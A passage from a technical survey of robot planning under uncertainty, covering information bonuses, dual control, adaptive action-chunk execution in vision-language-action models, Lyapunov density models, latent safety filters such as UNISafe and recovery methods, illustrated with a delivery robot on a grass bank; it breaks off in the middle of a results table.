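A fix that takes less computation is to add a bonus for each bit of information gained. Looking provides one bit, so with a bonus of β per bit, "look, then go left" scores β − 1, which beats the other fixed sequences if β is more than 1. The robot then looks, replans with what it has learned and goes home, earning the same 9 as the closed-loop plan.

The bonus must count only what the robot learns before it enters a corridor. Falling down the drop also reveals which corridor led home, so if the planner counted that information, "go left" would earn β and always score higher than looking.

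The size of the bonus is also hard to choose. If the look is only 85 percent accurate, looking and then following the result is worth 6 on average, but the look provides only 0.39 bits. The bonus then has to exceed 2.6 per bit before the robot looks. At 3 per bit, the robot would also accept a loss of 1 to learn which of two equally likely colours someone had painted the wall. Bits measure how much uncertainty an observation removes, which can be very different from how much the observation is worth.

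### Dual control

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described the general problem in 1960. A controller of an uncertain process has to both steer it toward a goal and probe it to learn how it responds, which Feldbaum called dual control. Dynamic programming, which works backward from the final step to find the best action at each step, solves the problem in principle. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) notes that the calculation is generally intractable in practice.

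One common approximation is open-loop feedback control, which follows the same cycle as MPC. *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009), a set of lecture notes, describes a controller that finds the fixed action sequence with the lowest expected cost under its current belief, ignoring any future observations, and plans again after the first action. A robot at the corridors plans this way when it scores fixed sequences and replans at every step. The control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas proved that the expected cost of open-loop feedback control is never higher than that of the best fixed sequence carried out without observing. The lecture notes describe this result as not "terribly exciting", because fixed sequences often do very badly when there are disturbances. At the corridors, both methods score 0 although 9 is available. A cruder method, which treats its best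 estimate as certain, can do even worse than the best fixed sequence.

In *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) distinguish feedback policies from closed-loop policies. A feedback policy adapts only passively, using whatever information arrives, while a closed-loop policy can adapt actively because it takes future observations into account when choosing the current action.

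Active adaptation matters only if the agent's actions affect its later uncertainty, an influence control theorists call the dual effect. Moving doesn't make a robot more certain of its position if its position sensor is equally accurate everywhere. But if the sensor is more accurate near the top of a bank, where the fog is thinner, driving uphill does make the robot more certain, and a planner that ignores this undervalues the climb.

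*Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (2019) distinguishes two ways to build a dual controller. An explicit controller adds a probing term to its objective, like the bonus at the corridors. An implicit controller accounts for how probing will improve later control, which takes more computation but leaves no bonus to tune. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) takes the explicit approach, penalizing plans that would provide too little information, and finds strategies no worse than open-loop feedback control. It also proves that a controller can beat the best fixed sequence of actions only if there is mutual information between its actions and the state of the system. At the corridors, this means the robot's turn has to depend on which way leads home.

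*Receding Horizon Curiosity* (Schultheis, Belousov et al., 2019) tested planning solely to gain information. The agent finds the fixed sequence of actions that should teach it the most about the system's dynamics, carries out the whole sequence, updates its model and repeats. On three classic control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum, it learned an accurate model faster than the other exploration methods tested.

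Real trajectories soon departed from the planned ones, so the researchers rewarded information at every step instead of only at the end. They also used a crude prediction of only the average outcome, which reduced the computation enough to let them replan more often. This approach suits a pendulum, which can swing anywhere without damage.

### Trying something else after a failure

Whether left or right leads home, the best action is to go that way at once. Looking is suboptimal in both cases, but it is the best choice for a robot that doesn't know which case it is in. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) prove more generally, in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, that an agent's best policy can include actions that are suboptimal in every environment it considers possible.

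The epistemic POMDP is one explanation of why trained agents fail in new situations. Limited training data D leaves many possible environments M, each with a probability P(M | D). In an epistemic POMDP, one environment is drawn from this distribution at the start of each episode and stays fixed. The agent sees its state but not which environment it is in, so the problem is partially observable even if the agent's sensors show the full state. If the prior over environments is correct, a policy's average return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return when tested.

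In the first experiment, an agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture. Each wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent keeps guessing on the same picture until it is right. An agent trained with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, always gives the same answer to the same picture, so if its first guess is wrong, it repeats that guess for the rest of the episode. The best policy tries the most likely label first and never repeats one that has failed.

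Suppose an agent gives a picture a 60 percent chance of being a trainer, 30 percent of being a boot and 10 percent of being a sandal. Elimination makes 0.5 wrong guesses on average. A policy that always answers "trainer" has a 40 percent chance of never being right. A policy without memory can't eliminate anything, so it does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It makes about 1.7 wrong guesses on average.

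The robot on the bank can get stuck in the same way. When it reverses, its wheels spin and the camera image barely changes, so a policy without memory sends the same command again. A robot that remembers the attempt can lower its estimate of how likely the grass is to grip and try a shallower angle. It must observe the failure first, so a long execution length delays each new attempt.

Elimination works in the clothing task because a wrong guess has only minor consequences. At the corridors, the robot should gather information before it tries anything, because a wrong guess ends in the drop.

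For larger problems, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on different random samples of the training levels, penalising each for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy assigns each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. It therefore keeps any action that at least one of the four favours. They trained it on 200 levels of each of four video games and tested it on new levels. It clearly beat a standard agent on three games and matched it on the fourth. The method varies its actions by chance instead of recording what failed, so it only approximates elimination.

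### Exploring for a whole horizon

Some information appears only after many steps in the same direction. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, give an algorithm for this called BayesExp. It assumes that the true environment is one of K known candidates, and starts with equal probabilities for all of them. An agent that just follows the policy with the highest expected reward soon predicts the results of its own behaviour well, but may learn nothing about actions it never takes. BayesExp adds periods of exploration:

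1. List the policies that would be best in each remaining candidate, plus the one with the highest expected reward overall.
2. For each policy, calculate how far any candidate's predictions for the next d steps differ from the average prediction, weighted by the starting probabilities and updated with what the agent has seen.
3. If the largest difference exceeds a threshold, follow that policy for exactly d steps. Otherwise, take one step of the policy with the highest expected reward.
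4. Discard any candidate that has differed from the average too much in total. The average converges quickly on the true environment's predictions, so such a candidate is probably false.

The difference here is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an earlier version that starts exploring when the expected information gain exceeds a threshold. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, describes the result as bursts of exploration.

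The number d is the effective horizon, beyond which discounted rewards hardly matter. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the highest possible value is 10, and the permitted loss of value ε is 0.6, then d is about 50 steps, or five seconds for the delivery robot.

The proof depends on the agent finishing each exploration period. Each finished period adds at least a minimum amount to some candidate's total, and the algorithm discards candidates whose totals grow too large, so the number of periods is limited. But the difference that triggers a period is calculated for d steps under a single policy. Suppose two maps of the bank differ only in whether a hedge has a gap 40 steps away. A robot that turns back after five steps never learns which map is right, so it could keep setting off to look for the gap.

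In these periods, the agent commits to a policy rather than a fixed list of commands. It can still observe after each step and steer accordingly, as long as it keeps heading for the hedge. This lets it avoid dithering without acting on old observations.

However, the guarantee is too weak to protect a robot in an emergency. With 10 candidates and 90 percent confidence, the bound allows about 480 million steps on which the agent's expected return falls short by more than ε. At ten steps a second, that is a year and a half. BayesExp learns much faster when the candidates are easy to tell apart, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that for some sets of candidates no algorithm can do much better than the bound.

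The guarantee also compares the agent with the best that is still possible from its current position. By this measure, a robot that has driven into the canal and can no longer do anything useful makes no further errors. Entering a corridor distinguishes the two possibilities as well as looking does, so BayesExp's exploration rule doesn't favor looking.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) uses a similar commitment. The agent draws one environment at random according to its beliefs, follows that environment's best policy for a whole effective horizon, and draws again. The agent would never look at the corridors, because looking isn't the best action in either environment.

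### Action chunks in current robot policies

Many current robots use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a block of future actions, called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the model produces another. Designers have usually set in advance how many actions the robot carries out from each chunk, but several recent methods adjust this number during the task.

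Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, use the model's uncertainty about its own actions. Their method, DUAC, applies to flow-matching models, which turn random noise into an action chunk in a series of small steps. Let τ be the progress of this process, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished chunk. The uncertainty of the i-th action is

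Uᵢ = ((1 − τ)² / τ) · [D + (1 − τ) · Tr(∂vᵢ/∂aᵢ)]

where D is the number of values in each action, such as joint movements, and v is the direction in which the model is changing the unfinished actions. The trace, Tr, is strongly negative when slightly different unfinished actions converge on the same result, which makes the uncertainty low. The researchers measure this at τ = 0.9, when the chunk is nearly complete.

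DUAC then averages the uncertainty over the first action, the first two, the first three and so on. The robot stops just before the action that raises the average most. If the uncertainties are 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 and 6, the averages are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2.7. The fifth action raises the average most, so the robot carries out the first four.

Ben-Ami and colleagues compared DUAC with fixed lengths and with AAC, an earlier method that generates many chunks and measures how much they vary. The table gives success rates on simulated kitchen tasks.

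| Execution length | Rotation tasks | Button tasks | All tasks | Decisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 26.8% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 19.0 |
| Always 50 | 30.8% | 32.3% | 49.8% | 9.7 |
| AAC | 25.8% | 43.7% | 47.1% | 18.4 |
| DUAC | 31.0% | 43.0% | 52.3% | 16.2 |

The shorter fixed length worked better for pressing a button, which needs precision, and the longer one worked better for rotation. DUAC roughly matched the better fixed length on both tasks. AAC did worse overall than either fixed length, and one possible reason is that it treats a choice between good strategies as uncertainty. When a robot had to put two pots on a stove, AAC's sampled chunks could start with different pots. AAC replanned more often than DUAC on this task, and both had a 75 percent success rate. In another test, AAC took 583 milliseconds to produce a chunk, compared with 204 for DUAC and 68 for a fixed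 length.

These methods help less when the policy itself is poor. When researchers moved objects away from their usual positions, DUAC had an overall success rate of 49.2 percent, compared with 47.2 percent for a fixed length of 10 actions. At the largest displacement, success rose only from 10.2 to 11.7 percent.

DUAC's rule also depends only on where uncertainty rises within a chunk. If every action became ten times as uncertain, the robot would still carry out the same number of actions before planning again. On the grass bank, where all its actions may be uncertain, the rule could have the robot carry out as many as it would on the path.

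Another way to choose how many actions to carry out is to predict their effects. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) presents a method that does this and learns from task outcomes how far to trust a chunk of planned actions. On three real-world tasks, the method succeeded 74.4 percent of the time, compared with 41.1 percent for a fixed length of 10 actions and 40.0 percent for 30. It replanned 12.9 times per run, about as often as the fixed length of 30, so most of its advantage over that setting must come from when it replanned.

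The best times to replan tend to be near contact or when the motion changes. Within one run, *PACE* (2026) carried out between 14 and 37 steps before replanning. The longest stretch covered a smooth approach to a shoe, and the shortest covered a slow transition between movements. *Denoising Tells When to Replan* (2026) similarly carries out fewer actions before replanning around contact and delicate movements. On one set of simulated tasks, it raised the success rate from 94.8 to 98.0 percent while cutting the number of replans by 43 percent.

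In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) instead have the robot plan its sequence of subgoals before it moves. Their system searches through possible sequences of subgoals, such as picking up a spoon, and scores each step by its chance of success, which it learns to predict from successful and failed demonstrations. A lower-level controller then carries out the chosen sequence, responding to new observations during each subgoal. Searching in advance lets the robot act in real time, but it chooses the subgoals based on what it observed at the start.

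### Learning when to replan

Sundar and colleagues trained a small network to decide when to replan. Their agent uses a Dreamer world model to imagine 256 futures of about 15 steps each. It picks one with high predicted reward and high uncertainty, so it seeks out unfamiliar states, unlike a robot trying to get back to its path. At each step, the network receives the latest observation, the agent's position in the plan and the state the plan should lead to. It then selects a replanning probability of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

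The researchers square the probability of replanning before using it, so 0.5 becomes 0.25. This discourages replanning without adding a penalty for it. The agent learned to follow each plan for two or three steps on average, sometimes longer, and replanned less often as training continued.

When the agent replanned at every step instead, it wavered between plans and did worse, both in a maze and in the survival game Crafter. The full method also beat a Dreamer agent without the planner, finishing the hardest mazes in 20 percent fewer steps and earning about 20 percent more reward in Crafter. It did clearly better on three of six control tasks, mainly those with contact or more variable motion.

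The network learned when to replan by training on the same kinds of mazes and games used to test it, so its decisions may be as unreliable in an OOD state as those of any other learned policy. A short, fixed execution length is a safer default in such states, at least until the robot has evidence that its predictions are accurate.

### Signs of a poor execution length

When the execution length is too long, an agent keeps responding to a situation that has changed. A robot's wheels keep spinning after losing traction, or a gripper closes on empty air because the object has slipped. Such failures often come late in a task. In an example from *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026), two policies opened a drawer and picked up a bowl, but the one without adaptive execution failed at the final placement. In the robot's logs, prediction error grows during each block of actions and falls when the robot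 observes again. New plans also differ sharply from the unexecuted actions in the old ones.

When the execution length is too short, the agent changes course even though nothing around it has changed. It moves jerkily, switches between equally good routes, and abandons detours before it can learn anything from them. In the logs, successive plans contradict each other even though the observations match the predictions. If planning is slow, the robot may also pause between actions or keep following an old command while it computes the next one.

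On the bank, the delivery robot could replan its wheel commands every two or three steps while still aiming to return to the path. At half a metre per second, it would travel 10 to 15 cm between observations. It should drop that aim only for a reason set in advance, such as a steeper tilt or repeated wheel slip, not because another route scores slightly better. Before it starts, its planner also needs either a closed-loop plan or a bonus for gathering information.

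## Seeing dangers that lie beyond the planning horizon

Suppose a paved ramp off the footpath is too steep for the delivery robot to climb or stop on. In training, the robot rolled down the first four metres several times, and each time a person caught it there. At half a metre per second, a 20-step plan covers one metre. At the top of the ramp, every state in the plan is familiar, so an uncertainty penalty gives the planner no reason to keep off it. The plan first reaches the end of the training data when the robot is three metres down, and by then the robot can't stop.

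Replanning doesn't help, because the first action was the mistake. A horizon of more than 80 steps would have revealed the problem, but *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) notes that longer horizons take more computation and accumulate more model error. The paper cites planners that look 10 or 20 steps ahead, roughly 1/150 of the task's length.

### Why no fixed horizon is long enough

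Kang and colleagues also prove that for any planning horizon, there is a dataset on which the planner fails even with a perfect model. In their example, an agent stands at 0 on a number line. Each action adds a whole number to its position, and the reward equals the number added.

Suppose the planning horizon is 20 and the training data comes from a person who walks either left or right from 0, one step at a time. The walk to the left ends at −20, where the person stands still. The walk to the right ends at 20, where the person makes one of 100 possible moves at random. Each step of either walk makes up 1/42 of the data, and each of the 100 random moves makes up 1/4,200.

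A planner that looks 20 steps ahead and allows only moves with a probability of at least 1/42 chooses to go right, because 20 steps to the right satisfy the limit and earn the most reward. After the first step, the data contains only moves to the right, so the agent has to continue to position 20, where every move is rare. If it had gone left, it could have stayed in well-covered states forever. A planner with a longer horizon can fail in the same way if the walk is longer and there are more random moves.

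### Scoring a route by its worst point

The remedy is to calculate in advance how unfamiliar the agent's future will have to become. Kang and colleagues do this with a Lyapunov density model, named after the functions that control engineers use to prove that a system can stay near a resting point. For a state s₀ and an action a₀, its value is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [ max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(sₜ, aₜ) ]

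where P is the density of the training data. The maximum finds the least familiar point on a route, and the minimum chooses the route on which that point is as familiar as possible. G therefore stores the worst point on the best future path.

Suppose one action leads to densities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, and another leads to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The first action has the higher average, 0.58, but its score is only 0.05, while the second action scores 0.5. G is the negative logarithm of the score, so it is 3.0 for the first action and 0.69 for the second, and a lower G is better.

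An algorithm can calculate G without listing every route. It starts with G equal to E(s, a) = −log P(s, a) and repeats the update

G(s, a) ← max{ E(s, a), γ · min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor, which is 1 in the simplest case. On the first route, the last step has a value of 3.0. One update raises the step before it from 0.22 to 3.0, and the next raises the first step from 0.11 to 3.0. The warning moves back one step per update until it reaches an action at which the agent still has a choice. For larger problems, Kang and colleagues train a network to approximate G from recorded transitions, together with a policy that looks for the action with the lowest G.

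The planner then accepts only actions for which G is at most −log c, where c is the lowest density that the designer will tolerate. If G is exact and the system is deterministic, every accepted action leads to a state with another acceptable action, so the agent can keep the density at c or above forever. The states that have an acceptable action form what control engineers call a control-invariant set. A planner that looks only one step ahead can therefore stay in familiar states as reliably as one that looks further.

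The errors in a learned G weaken the guarantee. Discounting also weakens it, because distant unfamiliar states count for less. With γ = 0.99 and no errors, a threshold of 0.5 guarantees a density of only 0.15 a hundred steps later.

The training data also has to contain the actions that keep the agent in familiar states. Kang and colleagues show this with a system that spirals outward unless a controller acts on it. When the data came from random actions centred on zero, the agent could stay where data density was high only in a very small region. When the data came from a noisy controller that stabilized the system, the agent could do so in most of the dense region. For the delivery robot, this is a reason to record braking and turning back at the edge of the path as well as ordinary driving.

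This score is much less useful to a robot that has already left familiar states. If the density on the grass is 0.01, a route home with densities of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.9 scores 0.01, and so does staying on the grass forever. The score penalizes moving to even less familiar states but doesn't reward returning to familiar ones.

### Tests of the Lyapunov density model

Kang and colleagues tested the Lyapunov density model on a simulated one-legged hopper, a lunar lander and a simulated patient whose insulin the agent controlled. They compared it with a plain limit on density, a limit on ensemble variance and no limit. The Lyapunov density model did best on all three tasks when each method used its best threshold. A loose threshold let the hopper fall over, a medium one let it hop to its goal, and a strict one made it stand still.

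Two details limit what this comparison shows. All the planners looked only one step ahead, so the experiments don't show how much the method gains over an ordinary 20-step plan. For the hopper and the lander, the researchers also manually assigned a low density to points where a run had ended early, so G contained some information about failure as well as familiarity. This probably helped the method, because they used falls and crashes to measure how often an agent left its training distribution.

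Later work has used the same function in other ways. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026), for instance, uses it to filter an agent's predicted trajectories after training.

### Filters that override unsafe actions

A Lyapunov density model would let the robot stop in the middle of the road crossing because its data covers the crossing well. To deal with danger directly, a designer can replace the density with a measure of safety and keep the rest of the calculation. Bajcsy's lecture notes, *Controlling in Distribution*, describe the two calculations as versions of one problem. The safety version is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, an established method for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable.

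Until recently, reachability analysis required equations for the system and a written definition of failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the equations with a learned world model and the written definition with a classifier. In one example, a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets by the bottom. If it pulls too quickly, it reaches a point where the sweets will spill whatever it does next, even though none have left the bag yet.

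Their classifier gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The safety value V follows the safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Higher values are better here, so the minimum and maximum are swapped. Suppose the delivery robot is rolling toward the canal, and the margins along its best route are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4. Its value is already −0.4, the lowest of these, although its current margin is a comfortable 0.6. If the robot could have kept the margins at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 by braking a second earlier, its value at that moment was 0.5.

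A latent safety filter uses V to check each action that the task policy proposes. It predicts the next state z′ and applies a simple rule:

- If V(z′) is above a small threshold δ, carry out the proposed action.
- Otherwise, carry out the action that leads to the highest V.

The filter looks only one step ahead while the robot is running, because V already includes what can happen later.

To learn V from a network's predictions, the researchers have to discount the future:

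V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Discounting brings back a kind of horizon. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure n steps away and −1 from then on. The value is then 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.85 and a failure five steps away, the value is +0.11, which counts as safe. With γ = 0.9999, the failure would have to be nearly 7,000 steps away for the state to count as safe. Some later work starts training with γ = 0.85 and raises it to 0.9999.

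The filter cut safety failures by 63.6 percent compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. Nakamura and colleagues stress that any assurance covers only the world as the robot's model represents it. A model with no data on the canal can predict that the robot will roll safely across the water, so V will be high at the water's edge.

### Counting uncertainty as failure

Seo and colleagues address this gap with a filter called UNISafe, which treats high uncertainty as another kind of failure. The margin becomes

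min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where u is the disagreement within an ensemble (the Jensen–Rényi divergence), ε is a threshold set by conformal calibration, and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin turns negative when u exceeds ε. Because V carries the worst point backward, the filter can reject an action whose own outcome is predictable if every route from there leads to unpredictable ones. On the ramp, it could step in at the top.

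In their main simulated test, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. They trained the world model on 3,000 attempts, including failures, and ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Known failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 14% |
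| UNISafe with total variance | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |
| UNISafe with Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |

A filter that ignored uncertainty reduced the failure rate from 0.41 to 0.30, and UNISafe reduced it to 0.20. A variant that used total variance failed slightly less often than UNISafe but left more than a quarter of its runs unfinished, probably because it also reacts to ordinary noise. The filter trained only on successes had to treat every failure as unfamiliar and had a failure rate of 0.28, so labelled examples of failure are useful.

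UNISafe has a larger advantage over a filter that ignores uncertainty when there is less data about danger. In a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 expert trajectories, which never entered a doomed state, with a varying number of random ones. With no random trajectories, UNISafe classified states with a balanced accuracy of 0.84, while the other filter scored 0.50, no better than chance. With 50, the scores were 0.93 and 0.84. With 500, both scored 0.97.

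They also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that had to pull blocks from a Jenga tower without toppling it. The training data contained 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 runs in which the arm touched nothing. The researchers then replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8 percent of replays with UNISafe and 82 percent with the filter that ignores uncertainty, even though that filter had a stricter threshold.

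A replay doesn't respond to what the filter does, so this test measures how well UNISafe stops a bad sequence, not whether a person or policy could then finish the move. UNISafe also assumes the robot starts in a safe and familiar state, so it could have kept the delivery robot off the grass bank but doesn't assure its safety once it is there.

### Confident and wrong

An ensemble can agree on a false prediction, in which case UNISafe gives no warning. Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrated this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that travelled 1.5 times as fast on a slippery patch as it had in training. They trained the world model on 1,500 trajectories without the patch. When the car drove onto the patch, the ensemble's disagreement hardly changed and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the disagreement showed no noticeable difference between the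 patch and its surroundings. The car's positions and steering commands were familiar from training, and only their effects had changed.

A second kind of filter, ACoFi, failed on the same patch. It becomes stricter when the learned value of an action differs from the value calculated one step later. But both values came from the same wrong model, so they could match even when both were wrong.

Ensemble disagreement may also be unreliable here because UNISafe learns its safety values from predicted sequences of up to 30 steps. Berger and colleagues found that long predictions tend to drift back to familiar states while disagreement falls, and they name UNISafe among the methods that assume disagreement remains informative. A value function trained on such predictions could rate a state as safe because of an escape that doesn't exist. Neither paper measures how many of UNISafe's remaining failures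 have this cause.

UNISafe can also be too cautious. In another of Cao and Bansal's simulations, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They created a mismatch between the world model and the task by changing the length of the model's time step or giving it old images. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate under these shifts, but it often stalled because the ensemble's disagreement kept crossing the threshold and triggering the safety policy. Cao and Bansal suspect that the ensemble disagreed more often here than in the car task because contact and high-dimensional images make prediction harder.

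### Widening the set of plausible states

Cao and Bansal's alternative measures the world model's errors as they happen. At each step it does the following:

1. Infer the current latent state from the new observation and measure its distance from the state that the model had predicted.
2. Add that error to a record and use the record to set a radius.
3. Predict the next state and consider every latent state within that radius of it.
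4. Search for the lowest safety value among them, and override the proposed action if that value is too low.

Suppose the predicted next state has a safety value of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.15. If the lowest value within a radius of 0.5 is 0.25, the robot keeps following the task policy. If the wheels start to slip and the radius grows to 2, the lowest value might fall to 0.1, and the filter takes over. When predictions are accurate again, the radius shrinks and the task policy regains control.

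The radius is a percentile of recent errors, and the percentile adapts. With Cao and Bansal's settings, the filter starts at the 80th percentile. Each error larger than the radius raises the percentile by four points, and each smaller error lowers it by one, so the percentile stays steady on average when one error in five exceeds the radius. A separate calibration on recorded runs sets a maximum radius. The filter begins each run at that maximum because it has no recent errors yet.

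A theorem limits how often the errors exceed the radius, but the limit is loose. For a very long run, the limit is 30 percent of steps with 95 percent confidence under the simulated arm's settings, and 45 percent with 75 percent confidence under the real arm's. The limit is higher for shorter runs. The theorem also assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs, which isn't true of a run across a newly slippery patch.

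The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery patch, and the filter steered the car clear of the obstacle. On the globe task under shift, the method had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the filter that ignored uncertainty. Its share of unfinished runs also rose, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished run is less harmful than a broken vase, which is fair as long as the robot stops somewhere safe.

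They then ran 480 trials on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, testing each of four filters on 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes in each of three conditions. Under ordinary conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new method still did. When the world model received images that were ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new method. Old images still look familiar, which may be why the ensemble didn't react. Because these trials were replays, like the Jenga test, UNISafe had no opportunity to stall.

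Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. It also takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other methods, which was still fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second. Being reactive is the most important limitation for the delivery robot. A small slip at the top of the bank would make it more careful lower down, but if it first slips at the water's edge, the warning may come too late to help.

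A set of nearby latent states can also include physically impossible ones, and a filter that guards against those will refuse safe actions. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a car whose steering sometimes reverses. Driving straight past an obstacle is safe whether or not the steering is reversed, but a filter may reject it if the set includes a sudden turn that the car can't make.

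They build the set from alternatives close to the model's own predicted distribution and exclude states that an OOD detector rejects. On a real robot arm, their filter reduced failures from 44 to 13 percent. Their set represents variation that was present in the training data but not observed, such as how oily a spatula was. The errors that Cao and Bansal use can also reveal a change that the training data never contained.

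### Measuring over-caution

Some over-caution comes from the latent states. If the encoder maps a safe situation and a dangerous one to the same latent state, a filter that rarely accepts dangerous situations will refuse both. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how often this happens. They group recorded steps into cells with similar latent states and actions, then calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

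Suppose 1,000 recorded steps were safe and 700 of them lie in cells that also contain at least one unsafe step, so the overlap is 70 percent. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse those 700 safe steps to refuse every unsafe one. Mootz and colleagues prove that any such filter that accepts no unsafe step in the data must refuse a share of safe steps at least as large as the overlap. A trained classifier can do better because it can make different decisions within a cell.

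The researchers compared three designs on a simulated ball in a maze, where a block visible only to the camera appeared in a random place. The first design trains a classifier on the latent states of an ordinary world model. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's own training, as UNISafe does. The third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. They set every filter to accept about 2 percent of dangerous actions, and the ball braked whenever a filter refused an action.

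| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of its goals, but 37 percent of its runs ended against a wall and 11 percent against the block. With the separate encoder, those figures fell to 6 and 1 percent.

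The first two designs were over-cautious because their latent states contained little or no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so the same action was dangerous in one and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, while the separate encoder's filter was right about both in 86 percent of pairs.

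The fourth column of the table shows that a filter can be both over-cautious and unsafe. All three filters met the 2 percent limit on average, but the first accepted 15 percent of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. It met the limit by refusing many actions near the walls, where it could calculate the danger from the ball's position and speed. A delivery robot's filter could pass a similar test by being cautious at kerbs, even if it missed most bicycles.

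The study covers one maze and one world model, and it didn't test UNISafe itself. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap each time, but its overlap was 52 to 54 percent with half as many latent cells and 37 percent with twice as many. The 2 percent limit applies to random actions like those in the recorded data. A planner searches for actions with high predicted reward, so the actions it proposes may be dangerous in ways that random ones rarely are.

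## Steering an agent back once it has left familiar states

The delivery robot is already on the grass bank, so a safety filter can no longer keep it off, and the robot has to get back to familiar states. It could correct its usual actions as it drives, which requires a model of where those actions lead. It could learn a way back by trial and error, which requires time and room for mistakes. It could also use corrections it practised before the accident, or follow a script.

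### Correcting actions on the move

Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, add recovery to a trained policy without changing the policy itself. Theirs is a diffusion policy for a robot arm, trained only on expert demonstrations, and they adjust its action chunks while it is still removing noise from them. At each decision, the method works as follows:

1. Encode the camera image as a latent state z and measure δ(z), its squared distance from the nearest state in the expert demonstrations.
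2. If δ(z) is no higher than a threshold τ, use the policy's chunk as it is.
3. Otherwise, predict with a learned dynamics model where the unfinished chunk would lead, and measure how far that predicted state is from the nearest expert state.
4. Shift the actions slightly in the direction that shortens this distance. Repeat steps 3 and 4 during the last 10 of the 100 noise-removal steps.
5. Carry out the first part of the chunk, such as 8 actions out of 16, then observe and start again.

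Suppose the delivery robot's unfinished chunk of actions has a predicted distance of 9, and steering a little further left would lower it to 8.5. The method makes that change to the chunk and recalculates the distance. Meanwhile, the policy keeps removing noise, which keeps the chunk close to what the policy might have done anyway.

When Sun and Song dropped that restraint and searched for the actions with the lowest predicted distance, success on the Tool Hang task fell from 39 to 26 percent, about the same as with no correction. They suggest that an unrestrained search finds actions unfamiliar to both the policy and the dynamics model.

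Unlike the policy, the dynamics model needs training data that includes mistakes, because recovery depends on predicting where a clumsy action leads and how an arm can get back from an awkward position. Expert demonstrations provide little evidence of either, since they contain good actions in good states. Sun and Song therefore saved half-trained versions of the policy, let them attempt the task, and trained the dynamics model on all the resulting data, including failures, which required no human labels. On Tool Hang, success improved as they added attempts, up to about 300. On Transport, in which two arms hand over a hammer, the full method succeeded 85 percent of the time with this data and 73 percent when the extra data came from demonstrations with added noise.

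The same clumsy attempts are bad examples to copy. Adding them all to the policy's own training data lowered its success on Transport from 68 to 60 percent. Adding only the successful ones helped, but usually less than correcting the actions did, as these success rates from simulation show:

| Task | Policy alone | Retrained with successful attempts | Latent Policy Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
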